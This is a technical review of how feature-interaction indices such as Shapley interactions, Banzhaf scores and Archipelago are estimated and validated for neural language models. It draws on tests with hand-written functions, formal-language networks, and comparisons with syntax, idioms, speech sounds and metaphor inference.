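Uniformly random masks keep about half of the features. For a 1,000-word review, 95% of them keep between 469 and 531 words, and practically none resemble the original. A high R² therefore means that the surrogate predicts the model's response to half-masked text, but it doesn't guarantee a good prediction for the original. In the toy game, Faith-Banzhaf has the highest R² but mispredicts the full phrase, which Faith-Shap predicts correctly. A study should also report the error on the original input and a separate R² for masks that keep, say, 90% of the features.

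Edits that leave the text fluent, such as deleting a whole sentence, can further test an explanation. In the reworded trolley problem, Kang and colleagues found that many words in the final sentence, about not having stretched, pushed the small Llama model towards the wrong answer. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The increase supports the negative scores for the sentence as a whole, but the deletion doesn't test the three-way interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet".

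The score for a particular group can also be badly wrong even when the overall fit is good. Butler and colleagues note that a high R² implies accurate Fourier coefficients, which is true of the coefficients taken together. The unexplained share of the output's variance equals the sum of the squared errors in all the coefficients, divided by that variance. With an R² of 0.9, if all the other coefficients were exact, one could be wrong by as much as 0.32 standard deviations of the output. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair, which is four times its coefficient, could then be wrong by 1.3 standard deviations. Errors usually spread over many coefficients, but we can't confirm this from R² alone.

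Predicting a model's outputs also doesn't reveal its mechanism. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a logical model built from AND and OR interactions can predict a language model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. An AND interaction takes effect when all its features are present, and an OR interaction when at least one is. This result is weak evidence about mechanism because dividends, which are AND interactions, add up to the outputs of any value function. The negation rule and the lookup table from the first section would both get a surrogate with an R² of 1.

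Agreement with human judgement is another kind of evidence. For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues measured how many of the sentences in each method's top ten interactions annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every budget. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) counts SPEX's predictive fit as evidence of descriptive accuracy but questions the human comparison, because annotators marked items without grouping them, while SPEX returns combinations. The scoring rule makes this problem worse because a group made up only of marked sentences gets a full score even if it contains just one sentence, so a method can score well without finding that the model combines any of them.

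### Signs of a bad estimate

A surrogate with interactions should predict unseen masks better than an additive one fitted to the same runs. If it doesn't, the data do not support its interaction scores, even if the scores look plausible. A much better fit on training masks than on unseen masks, as with Liu's pairwise surrogate, indicates too many coefficients for the number of runs. More masks or a lower maximum order may help.

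A very negative R² usually means that the estimate failed, not that the index is unsuitable. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, Kang and colleagues report an average R² of −710.85 for third-order STII. The same index reached 0.81 on shorter reviews, so estimation error is the more likely cause. A 31-word text has 4,495 groups of three words, and the prediction for a half-masked version adds up hundreds of their scores, along with the sampling error in each. To check which explanation is right, a researcher can group the words into about ten features, run every mask (1,024 for ten features), and compare the estimated scores with the exact ones.

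Repeating the estimate with a fresh sample of masks shows which scores are stable. A pair whose score changes sign between samples should not appear in an explanation. For indices that satisfy efficiency, the scores should also sum to the correct total, but this check is uninformative for some estimators because they force the scores to do so.

The most informative check is to measure the top few interactions directly. Testing one pair takes much less compute than searching thousands. A researcher can draw 100 random contexts, run the model on the four masks needed to compute the pairwise difference in each, and average the 100 differences. These 400 runs give an estimate of the pair's Banzhaf interaction and its standard error without assuming sparsity or a hierarchy. The contexts have to be new because a search through many noisy scores tends to select pairs whose errors made their interactions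 look larger than they are.

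## Testing an index on models whose rules are known

Researchers apply an index to a model whose rule they already know to test whether the index, used with a particular stand-in, picks out the features that the rule combines. Repeated measurements can't show this, though they can confirm that an estimate is close to the exact score.

### Hand-written functions

The simplest model whose rules are known is a formula. In this table, every feature equals 1 in the input and 0 when removed. An exclusive or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1.

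| Function | Dividend of each feature | Dividend of each pair | Dividend of the triple | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | – | 0.5 |
| x₁ exclusive or x₂ | 1 | −2 | – | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A correct method finds no interaction in the sum and one interacting pair in each of the product and the exclusive or. Methods that only measure how much the output changes when both features are removed fail on the sum, because the output changes by 2 even though the features don't interact. Methods that first discard features with small Shapley values fail on the exclusive or. For the three-way product, the correct pair scores depend on how much of the triple's dividend the index assigns to pairs. The correct result also depends on the input. If x₂ is already 0, removing it changes nothing, so the exclusive or has no interaction.

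A method can identify the interacting pairs in a formula but miss them in a neural network that has learned the same formula. Oh tested methods on seven functions with interactions, including an exclusive or, a three-way product and a sum of two separate products. Each method was applied first to the formula itself and then to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy samples from it. If k pairs truly interact, a method's score is the fraction of those pairs that appear among its k highest-ranked pairs. The Shapley interaction index scored 1.00 on the formulas and 0.94 to 0.95 on the trained models. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that gives each pair one score for a whole dataset, also scored 1.00 on the formulas, but only 0.54 on the boosted trees and 0.15 on the neural networks. The trained models had learned the interactions, because Shapley interaction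 scores averaged over many inputs still ranked the true pairs first.

Finding the right pair is also easier than identifying how its features interact. Oh tested whether Shapley interaction scores could distinguish a feature that another one replaces from a feature that another one switches off. The signs and sizes of the scores never distinguished the two. Adding the combined score of all the other features raised accuracy across all interaction types from about 0.50 to about 0.89.

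### Archipelago's synthetic functions

Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago's detector on four functions of 40 features. The first contains many products of two features, and the other three contain all-or-nothing rules. The second function includes one rule that takes effect only when features 1 to 20 are all present and another that takes effect only when features 11 to 30 are all present. The third includes a rule that requires 20 features to be absent, and the fourth includes a rule that requires two features to be present and one to be absent. They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

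On the products, every method scored at least 0.94. On the all-or-nothing rules, Archipelago scored 1.0 and the others scored between 0.48 and 0.56. These rules suit Archipelago because it measures each pair in only two contexts, with all other features kept or all removed, and those are the contexts in which the large rules take effect. A random context that keeps each feature with probability 1/2 includes all 18 other features of a 20-feature rule about once in 262,000 draws.

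Calculated exactly, the Shapley interaction index ranks the pairs in the second function perfectly, giving every pair within a rule at least 2/19, or 0.11, and every other pair zero. The 0.50 in the published comparison must therefore come from the estimation, and the low scores of the Shapley indices do not reveal a flaw in the indices. Archipelago would fail in the opposite way on a joint effect that needs three features present and three others absent, because every pair would score zero in both of its contexts.

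### Agreement with human annotators

Tsang and colleagues also compared scores with human judgements. For a BERT sentiment classifier, they took each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores for phrases in film reviews and correlated them with labels that people had given those phrases on a five-point scale. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago's group score, 0.29 for STII and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. For an image classifier, they tested whether the scores separated the parts of a photograph that show the predicted object from the rest. Archipelago's AUC was 0.92, and the next best method's was 0.79.

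These results are weaker evidence than the recovery of a planted rule. The labels describe whole phrases, but a correct interaction score excludes the words' separate effects, so the two should often disagree. Integrated Gradients, which does not measure interactions, reached 0.74 on the same test.

Annotators also describe the text or the photograph rather than the network. If a classifier recognises dogs by the grass around them, a correct explanation will highlight the grass and be marked down, while a method that ignores the network and outlines the dog will get full marks. With a planted rule, explanations are scored against the rule the model uses.

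### Networks trained on formal languages

A formula is a poor substitute for a neural network, but a trained network may not follow the rule that generated its data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for explanation methods, avoids this problem by pairing synthetic data with networks built by hand. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, used a compromise they call a grey box. They wrote the rules of small artificial languages and trained networks on them until the networks classified every training and test string correctly as well-formed or corrupted.

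A probabilistic grammar generated the strings. Such a grammar is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability. For the simplest language, which Jumelet (2024) writes out in full in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the rules are to write one symbol twice and then keep adding random symbols until a rule ends the string. The study used three languages:

- **Identity rule.** The first two symbols match, as in "aabcb". Corrupted strings change one of the two, as in "cabcb". There were 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols.
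- **Dyck-2.** Round and square brackets are correctly nested. Corrupted strings replace one bracket with any other. There were 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets.
- **Palindromes.** The second half mirrors the first in a separate set of symbols, as in "abBA". There were 5,000 strings of up to 18 symbols.

The reported results are for LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Each had one layer of 20 units. Jumelet and Zuidema say that transformers gave similar results.

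Each grammar determines which symbols belong together, such as an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. For every symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked all possible partners by interaction score and recorded the true partner's relative position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Random interaction scores would place the true partner at about 0.5 on average. They compared seven methods, including Group Ablation, which measures the change in output when both symbols are removed. They combined these methods with up to eight ways of replacing removed symbols: an all-zero embedding, a fixed swap for another valid symbol, symbols from whole well-formed or corrupted strings, and several kinds of random replacement, one of which took the remaining symbols into account.

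The table gives each method's result with the all-zero embedding and with its best stand-in.

| Method | Identity rule: zero | Identity rule: best | Dyck-2: zero | Dyck-2: best | Palindromes: zero | Palindromes: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
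| STII | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The plain second derivative, which needs no stand-in, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but 0.41 on Dyck-2 and 0.52 on palindromes. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one of the stand-ins, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that they consistently fail is too strong.

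The choice of stand-in mattered at least as much as the choice of index. For Dyck-2, the best stand-in replaced round brackets with square ones and vice versa. In the string "()", keeping both brackets or swapping both gives a well-formed string, "()" or "[]", but swapping only one gives "[)" or "(]", which are not well-formed. If well-formed strings score 1 and others 0, the pairwise difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. With an all-zero embedding, the masked strings contain blanks, and the grammar doesn't define whether a string with blanks is well-formed, so there is no correct answer for the index to recover.

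However, identifying the table's best stand-ins required checking them against the grammar, which a researcher studying an unknown network can't do. The results with drawn replacements are therefore a more realistic guide. On Dyck-2, replacements that took the remaining brackets into account gave 0.99 for both Shapley indices.

Archipelago probably fails on Dyck-2 because of its merging step. One mismatched pair makes the whole string ill-formed, so swapping any two brackets has a non-additive effect, even if they are not partners. Every pair therefore interacts, and merging the pairs that share a bracket leaves one large group with nothing to rank. In the identity rule, only one pair interacts, so merging does no harm.

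Group Ablation's perfect score on Dyck-2 is also puzzling. Swapping a bracket and its partner leaves the string well-formed, while swapping two brackets that are not partners makes it ill-formed. The output of a network that follows the grammar therefore barely changes when partners are swapped, and the published formula gives them the smallest value. The method could score 1.00 only if its ranking was reversed.

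### Perfect accuracy does not guarantee the rule

Jumelet and Zuidema's Dyck-2 data are a counterexample to their argument that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by relying solely on the grammar. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and replacing any single bracket breaks at least one of these equalities. A network could therefore classify every training and test string correctly by counting brackets, without tracking how they nest. Such a network would also accept "([)]", which is not well-formed.

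Masking takes the network well outside its training data. A string of 20 brackets has 1,048,576 masked versions under the swap. Only 1,024 of them are well-formed, because each of the ten pairs must be kept or swapped together. Another 10,240 have exactly one mismatched pair, like some of the corrupted strings in training. The remaining 99% have at least two mismatched pairs, which never occurred in training. These are the strings on which a network that counts can differ from the grammar. Masking is much safer for the identity rule. Three symbols allow only nine combinations in the first two positions, so replacing symbols with other real symbols rarely creates anything new.

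The results suggest that the Dyck-2 network did more than count brackets. The Shapley interaction index consistently ranked the true partner of a given "(" first. No index could do this for a network that only counts, because every ")" in a string would be an equally good partner. But a low score would have been ambiguous, because either the index or the network could have caused it.

Some trained networks get perfect test results but have learned the wrong rules. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another network made no errors on about 44,600 training strings of letters and parentheses but accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses.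 Weiss and colleagues describe such cases as annoyingly frequent.

### How to check the network

The most direct check is to compare the network's and the grammar's classifications of the masked strings, which is possible whenever the masked positions are filled with real symbols. A string of 12 brackets has 4,096 masked versions, few enough to run them all. If the network classifies each one as the grammar does, and v(S) is its yes-or-no decision, the index must give the same scores for both, so any wrong ranking is due to the index. If the network and grammar disagree on some strings, the researcher can calculate the index separately for each, as Oh did with formulas and trained models, to see how much of the error comes from the index and how much from the network.

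Harder training data can rule out known shortcuts. For Dyck-2, adding corrupted strings like "([)]" would prevent a counting network from reaching perfect accuracy.

Shortcuts that are not known in advance have to be searched for. Weiss and colleagues used an algorithm called L\*, which has the network classify chosen strings and proposes a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, that would classify strings the same way. They built a second automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the network's classification showed which one was wrong. If it was the first, the string became a counterexample to it, and if it was the second, they refined the grouping. Comparing the resulting automaton with the intended language reveals the network's errors.

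In 400 seconds, this search found ten counterexamples to the proposed automata for a parentheses network, while random sampling found two. For the email network, random sampling found no counterexamples beyond the one supplied at the start. The search becomes very slow when a network's behaviour is complicated. Agreement between the two automata also doesn't prove that they match the network.

Even complete agreement with the grammar would not reveal the model's mechanism. The textbook way to check nested brackets uses a stack, a list in which the last bracket opened is the first to be closed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied two-layer transformers trained to generate strings of nested brackets and found that their attention patterns typically did not resemble a stack. The paper also proves that transformers can solve the task with or without stack-like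 attention patterns.

### From small networks to language models

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested the same methods on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of up to 14 tokens so that they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly. They assumed that each word's partner was its parent, the word it depends on in an automatic grammatical analysis.

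The best scores, 0.76 for Group Ablation and 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index, were well above chance but far from perfect. The stand-ins ranked differently than they had on Dyck-2. The all-zero embedding, one of the worst choices for Dyck-2, gave the Shapley interaction index its best result. With the missing symbols drawn together from real text, Group Ablation scored 0.94 on Dyck-2 but 0.49 on RoBERTa. Group Ablation's 0.76 is not evidence of interaction either, because a model that only added up the effects of its words could score above 0.5 if parent words had consistently larger or smaller effects than other words.

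Jumelet and Zuidema offer two possible explanations: either success on formal languages does not predict success on language models, or RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than they expected. Their experiment cannot distinguish between them, because nobody knows which rule RoBERTa follows. They call the difficulty of extending results from small models to large ones the Attribution Generalisation problem, and consider it unsolved.

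A test on a small language can still rule out methods. If an index misses a known rule in a 20-unit network, using a stand-in for which the grammar has a correct answer, there is little reason to trust it on a larger network. Passing is weaker evidence, because English has no equivalent of swapping round brackets for square ones, and many rules apply to a sentence at once.

Planting a known effect in more realistic data brings a test closer to real use. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits that check how a language model's answers vary with the attributes of a fictional persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. It uses the answers of three language models to build datasets that keep the separate effect of each attribute but contain no interactions. It then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. Any interaction reported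 when none has been planted is a false alarm, so the benchmark can measure false alarms, which a test using only true interactions can't do.

This benchmark plants the effect in the answers rather than the model, so it tests the statistics of detection but not the effects of masking. To test both, a researcher could add a rule to a large model's training data, for instance that two rare words together reverse the correct label. Jumelet and Zuidema cite earlier studies that planted shortcuts in this way to test single-feature scores. The researcher would still have to confirm, on masked inputs, that the model had learned the planted rule and not a simpler one.

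## Comparing interactions with linguistic structure, and why correlation is not enough

When a language model is trained on ordinary English, researchers have no planted rule to check its interaction scores against, but they can compare the scores with structures that linguists have described independently, such as the grammatical links between words. If the scores correlate with a structure across thousands of word pairs, the network tends to respond jointly to the inputs that the structure connects, but it may do so for reasons that have little to do with the structure itself.

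### Grammatical links in an LSTM

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, made an early comparison of this kind. Their network was an LSTM with one layer of 400 units that predicts the next word of a text. Instead of masking words, they used contextual decomposition, a method that follows the network's calculations and splits its internal state into a part due to chosen words and a remainder. If h_A is the part due to word A, the interdependence of two words is

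$$DI(A,B)=\frac{\lVert h_{AB}-(h_A+h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{AB}\rVert}.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Interdependence is zero if the parts due to the two words simply add up. It resembles the size of a pair's dividend, because each part should leave out the influence of all other words.

In one of Saphra and Lopez's examples, "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Because neighbouring words interact more whatever their grammar, they compared only pairs equally far apart in the sentence. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns, from closed ones, such as prepositions. Within these groups, interdependence broadly fell as the number of links rose, most clearly for words far apart in the sentence. *Word Interdependence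 Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the same pattern.

The method only approximates the network's calculations. The two parts of the state added up to the whole almost exactly, but Saphra and Lopez point out that this check doesn't detect the error in how the method divides credit between the chosen words and their interactions with the rest. The interdependence measure relies directly on that division.

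### The score used for GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, extended the comparison to transformers. They ran GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia text, cut each input to 20 tokens and used an automatic parser, spaCy, to find the grammatical links. For each pair of tokens, they measured the joint effect on the model's prediction of a third token, which is the next token for GPT-2 and a hidden one for BERT. They call their score STII and define it as

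$$\mathrm{STII}_{A,B}=\frac{\lVert\phi(\varnothing)-\phi(A)-\phi(B)+\phi(A,B)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(\varnothing)\rVert}.$$

The formula does not match the definition Singhvi and colleagues give before it, where φ(A) is the Shapley value of A. Under that definition, φ(∅) is zero because the empty set contributes nothing, so the formula would divide by zero. The formula makes sense if φ(A) is instead the model's output with A removed, which fits their remark that they scale the score by the result for the whole sequence. The numerator is then the size of the pairwise difference in the full context.

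On this reading, the three pairs of the toy game, "never fails", "never impress" and "fails impress", have interactions of 9, 4 and 3. Dividing by the full phrase's score of 4 gives 2.25, 1 and 0.75. The Shapley-Taylor index defined by Dhamdhere and colleagues gives 5, 0 and −1. Ignoring the sign gives 5, 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking of the last two pairs. Singhvi and colleagues also describe sampling random orders of the tokens to average over contexts, but their formula contains no such average. It is therefore unclear which quantity they calculated, although the formula suggests they used the single full context.

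The score is unsigned because it is the length of a vector of interactions, with one entry for the probability of each token in the model's vocabulary. Like any score based on probabilities, it can be positive even when the effects of two input tokens are additive on the logit scale.

Dividing by the length of the output makes the score depend on the model's confidence. The length is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens, so an interaction of the same absolute size gets a score ten times larger in the second case. Interactions may also shrink when the probability is spread out, but not necessarily by the same factor.

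### Results for syntax

In both models, the average score fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart and as the pair moved away from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by both distances and looked for an effect of grammar within each group. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of the pairs on two measures. A negative value means that two tokens tend to interact more when fewer links separate them.

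They considered pairs up to four positions apart and up to five positions from the predicted token, which makes 20 groups. They reported a correlation only if it was statistically significant and the group contained some directly linked pairs.

| Model | Groups reported | Negative | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| BERT | 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.09 to 0.04 |

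The correlation for GPT-2 is consistent but very weak, although Singhvi and colleagues describe it as strong. Squaring the correlations shows that syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. If we drew two token pairs from one group and guessed that the pair with fewer links had the higher score, we would be right about 52 or 53 times in 100, assuming both measures had a bell-shaped distribution.

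A correlation can be statistically significant here and still be weak. A correlation of 0.02, the smallest reported for BERT, needs about 9,600 independent pairs to reach significance, so the groups must be large. Token pairs from the same sentence share words and context, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. Leaving out the non-significant groups also makes the correlations look larger than the average over all groups.

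The control for position works better for GPT-2 than for BERT. GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the two distances determine exactly where both tokens are relative to the predicted one. BERT uses text on both sides of the hidden token. If two tokens are three positions apart and the nearer one is next to the hidden token, they may both be on its left, both on its right, or on opposite sides. The distance formulas put all these pairs in one group, although tokens on opposite sides may well interact differently from tokens on the same side. Sorting BERT's pairs by side as well would remove this problem.

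Words that the models split into several tokens cause another difficulty. Singhvi and colleagues give pairs of tokens from the same word a syntactic distance of zero. In an earlier experiment with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, they found that such tokens interact less than average in English, German and Turkish. If BERT behaves the same way, these pairs push its correlations towards positive values, and the effect of grammar on whole words should be measured without them.

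### A result that reversed before publication

The syntax results in the first section come from a March 2024 preprint, in which Singhvi and colleagues concluded that masked models rely more on syntax than autoregressive ones. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a 2023 workshop version, had already reported this. The version published in 2025 instead reports that the autoregressive model has the more consistent relationship with syntax.

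| | Preprint, 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum input length | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Stand-in for text | Padding token | No stand-in named |
| Sampling of token orders | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Syntax in GPT-2 | Negative correlations | Negative correlations |
| Syntax in BERT | Negative and stronger than in GPT-2 | Mixed signs |
| Idioms in GPT-2 | Stronger interaction only at larger distances | Stronger interaction at all distances |
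| Idioms in BERT | Stronger interaction at all distances | Stronger interaction at all distances |

Both versions use the same two models, collection of Wikipedia text, parser and interaction formula. Singhvi and colleagues do not mention the reversal in the published paper, so its cause is unknown. Possible causes include the shorter inputs and an unreported change in the code or the stand-in. Rerunning the published analysis with 50 tokens, and then with a different stand-in, would directly test the effects of input length and the stand-in.

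The explanations changed along with the results. In the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues suggested that syntactic structure limits how far BERT reduces the interactions between distant tokens. In the published version, they suggest that masked models handle position in less intuitive ways, which complicates the relationship with syntax. Both explanations are plausible, but each was proposed after the result it explains, and neither version tests its explanation.

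They also cite Saphra and Lopez as evidence that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently than masked models. That study supports only the autoregressive half of the comparison, because it examined an LSTM that predicts the next word and did not test a masked model.

The weak negative correlation in GPT-2 is the more secure finding because it appears in both versions and has the same direction as in the LSTM. Showing that either type of model relies more on syntax would take a new study, preferably with several models of each type. GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the objective alone.

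### Idioms

The meaning of an idiom such as "break a leg" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words, so a model that understands it should process the words jointly. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find multiword expressions and compared the interactions within them with the average for all token pairs at the same distances. The tagger distinguishes strong expressions such as "close call", whose words change meaning when combined, from weak ones, whose words merely tend to occur together. "Near miss" is weak because it describes a miss that was near.

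In both models, tokens in the same expression interacted more than average, and those in strong expressions interacted more than those in weak ones. The difference was larger when the predicted token was nearby. Stronger interactions within expressions also appear in the two earlier versions, although they differ on where the pattern is clearest.

The experiment's best feature is its contrast between strong and weak expressions. If words interacted only because they often occur together, weak expressions should score as high as strong ones. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that meaning, not only co-occurrence, drives the interactions. This would follow if the two kinds of expression were equally common and equally fixed in their wording, but the study doesn't match them on either property.

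The predicted token may also belong to the expression. After "kick the", predicting "bucket" requires both words, since either alone allows many other continuations. Their interaction would then be high because GPT-2 has memorised the phrase, whether or not it has learned that the phrase means "die". This could also explain why the difference is larger for nearby predictions. Restricting the analysis to predicted tokens outside the expression would test this.

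### Speech sounds

The speech experiment tests the more specific prediction that a model accounting for how consonants affect neighbouring vowels should show stronger interactions where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. Neighbouring consonants shape the sound of a vowel, so a listener has to take them into account to identify it, whereas many consonants are easier to identify in isolation.

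Singhvi and colleagues tested Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model trained on 960 hours of English. They used 198 recordings from volunteers, about 20 minutes in total, and located the boundaries between sounds with an automatic tool. They replaced short slices of the recordings with silence and measured the interactions between consecutive slices near each boundary, so all pairs were the same distance apart.

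Interactions were stronger at boundaries between consonants and vowels, as predicted. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound of "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours than consonants that briefly block the air, such as "p". Voiced consonants, which use the vocal cords, mostly had stronger interactions than their unvoiced counterparts, for example "b" compared with "p", although "z" and "s" were nearly equal. The preprint had also reported stronger interactions at consonant–vowel boundaries, using a different tool to locate them, so that finding does not depend on one tool. Singhvi and colleagues caution that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, because the mouth moves continuously from one sound to the next.

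Loudness predicts much the same ordering. Singhvi and colleagues note in the preprint that vowels and vowel-like consonants are generally louder than consonants made with a closed mouth. Replacing a loud slice with silence changes the input more than replacing a quiet one. In the product model from the section on removal, the interaction grows with the distance between each feature and its stand-in, so louder sounds would get higher scores even if the model treated all sounds alike. A stand-in with the same loudness as the removed slice, such as noise, would help separate the two explanations.

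### Metaphor and inference

In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) applied interactions to a task with a right answer. They gave language models a literal sentence and a metaphorical one and asked whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. For example, "The faculty meeting was a war" follows from "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive".

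The study used 1,500 such pairs, with up to three kinds of help. The first two were labels for the metaphor's source domain, the area of life it borrows from (here conflict), and its target domain, the thing it describes (here discussion). The third was a written explanation of why the sentences agree or conflict. GPT-4 supplied the two domain labels, and two human annotators who rated samples of them agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

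Each entry below gives two F1 scores, the first without worked examples in the prompt and the second with ten. The F1 score penalizes both missed answers and false ones.

| Model | Sentences only | With both domains | With explanation | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.632 / 0.784 | 0.643 / 0.739 | 0.839 / 0.858 | 0.845 / 0.855 |
| Llama 3B | 0.654 / 0.723 | 0.645 / 0.676 | 0.695 / 0.835 | 0.651 / 0.834 |
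| Gemma 27B | 0.913 / 0.869 | 0.894 / 0.813 | 0.873 / 0.688 | 0.947 / 0.603 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.799 / 0.889 | 0.685 / 0.813 | 0.569 / 0.863 | 0.745 / 0.932 |
| Llama 70B | 0.903 / 0.927 | 0.786 / 0.886 | 0.849 / 0.912 | 0.946 / 0.969 |

In Sengupta and colleagues' results, adding the explanation alone improved the score only for the two smallest models and lowered it in the other six settings, although they write that it improves the score in all settings. They correctly report that the best result included a source or target domain in 70% of the experiments, but the prompt also contained the explanation in all of those cases. Without the explanation, adding both domains lowered the score in nine of the ten settings.

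They calculated interactions only for the two smallest models, to limit computation. In one analysis, the features were the three kinds of help and v(S) was the F1 score. With Mistral and no worked examples, F1 was 0.547 with the source domain alone, 0.839 with the explanation alone, 0.803 with both and 0.632 with neither. The pairwise difference is 0.803 − 0.547 − 0.839 + 0.632 = 0.049.

Sengupta and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as a sign that the model gains additional information from combining the two components. Here, however, adding the source domain lowered the score by 0.085 without the explanation and by 0.036 with it. The interaction is positive because the source domain lowered the score less when the explanation was present. Reporting the four scores along with the interaction would prevent this misreading.

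For individual sentences, they divided the text into up to nine phrases. Adding the three kinds of help gives up to twelve features and 4,096 combinations. They discuss two correctly answered examples in detail. In the faculty meeting example, the phrase "a war" and the source domain "conflict/violence" both had high Shapley values. From such scores they infer that the model projects the structure of one domain onto another, in a way that parallels human interpretation, rather than simply imitating patterns.

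Two examples can't support that conclusion. "War", "conflict" and "aggressive" are closely associated words, so a model that matched related words would also give them high scores. A better test would replace the correct source domain with an incorrect but equally related label, since only a model that uses the mapping should be affected. The explanations are also a problem because they often reveal the answer.

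*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tests inference on several metaphor datasets. Its manual error analysis found that supposedly literal paraphrases written by models still contain metaphors. GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases and contradictions in the data that Sengupta and colleagues used, so some of the sentences intended as literal may not be. The 2025 paper concludes that surface features matter more than deep understanding.

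### Other explanations for the same pattern

In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "student trick" and "trick questions" are both pairs of neighbouring words. The words in the first pair are three grammatical links apart, while those in the second are one link apart. If "trick questions" has the stronger interaction, that is consistent with the network using grammatical links. But "trick questions" is also a familiar expression, a complete phrase and a pair of words with related meanings, while "student trick" is none of these here. A network sensitive to any one of these properties could produce the same difference.

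Familiarity is a serious alternative explanation because Saphra and Lopez showed experimentally that it affects interdependence. They generated a text of a million random symbols and inserted a rule in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol a fixed number of positions later, as "either" predicts "or". In one version, the phrases between these two symbols also occurred often elsewhere in the text, while in the other they occurred only there. In both versions, the closing symbol depended only on the opening symbol.

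The opening symbol nevertheless interacted much more with the phrase after it when the phrase was familiar. An LSTM trained on familiar phrases also failed to predict the closing symbol after unfamiliar ones. Saphra and Lopez take these results as evidence that LSTMs learn short phrases first and build longer relationships on top of them. A difference in interaction can therefore come from how often a phrase occurs, even when the same rule connects the symbols.

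Familiarity could explain the GPT-2 results without being a strong confound. Suppose familiar pairs tend to be closer in the grammar, so that familiarity has a correlation of −0.26 with syntactic distance, and it has a correlation of 0.26 with interaction. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects distance and interaction, the correlation between those two is −0.26 × 0.26 ≈ −0.07, which is in the middle of the range that Singhvi and colleagues report.

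The predictability of the target token is a separate confound. In the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in XLM-RoBERTa tend to be larger when the model is less certain of the token it has to predict. Dividing by the length of the output may contribute to this. The correlation with syntax would be too strong if closely linked words tend to precede tokens that are hard to predict, and too weak if they tend to precede easy ones. Neither version measures which kind of token they tend to precede.

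Word frequency and word class could also matter. Saphra and Lopez found no clear correlation between raw word frequency and interdependence in their LSTM, but that finding may not hold for GPT-2 or BERT. They controlled for word class, at least by separating open from closed classes. Singhvi and colleagues did not, so some of their correlation may reflect the difference between pairs like "the student" and pairs of nouns.

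| Other explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The network has memorised familiar phrases | Replace words with others of the same class, so that the grammar stays but the phrases become unfamiliar |
| Some tokens are harder to predict | Compare pairs that precede equally predictable tokens |
| Some words have larger effects | Match pairs by frequency, word class and the effect of removing each word alone |
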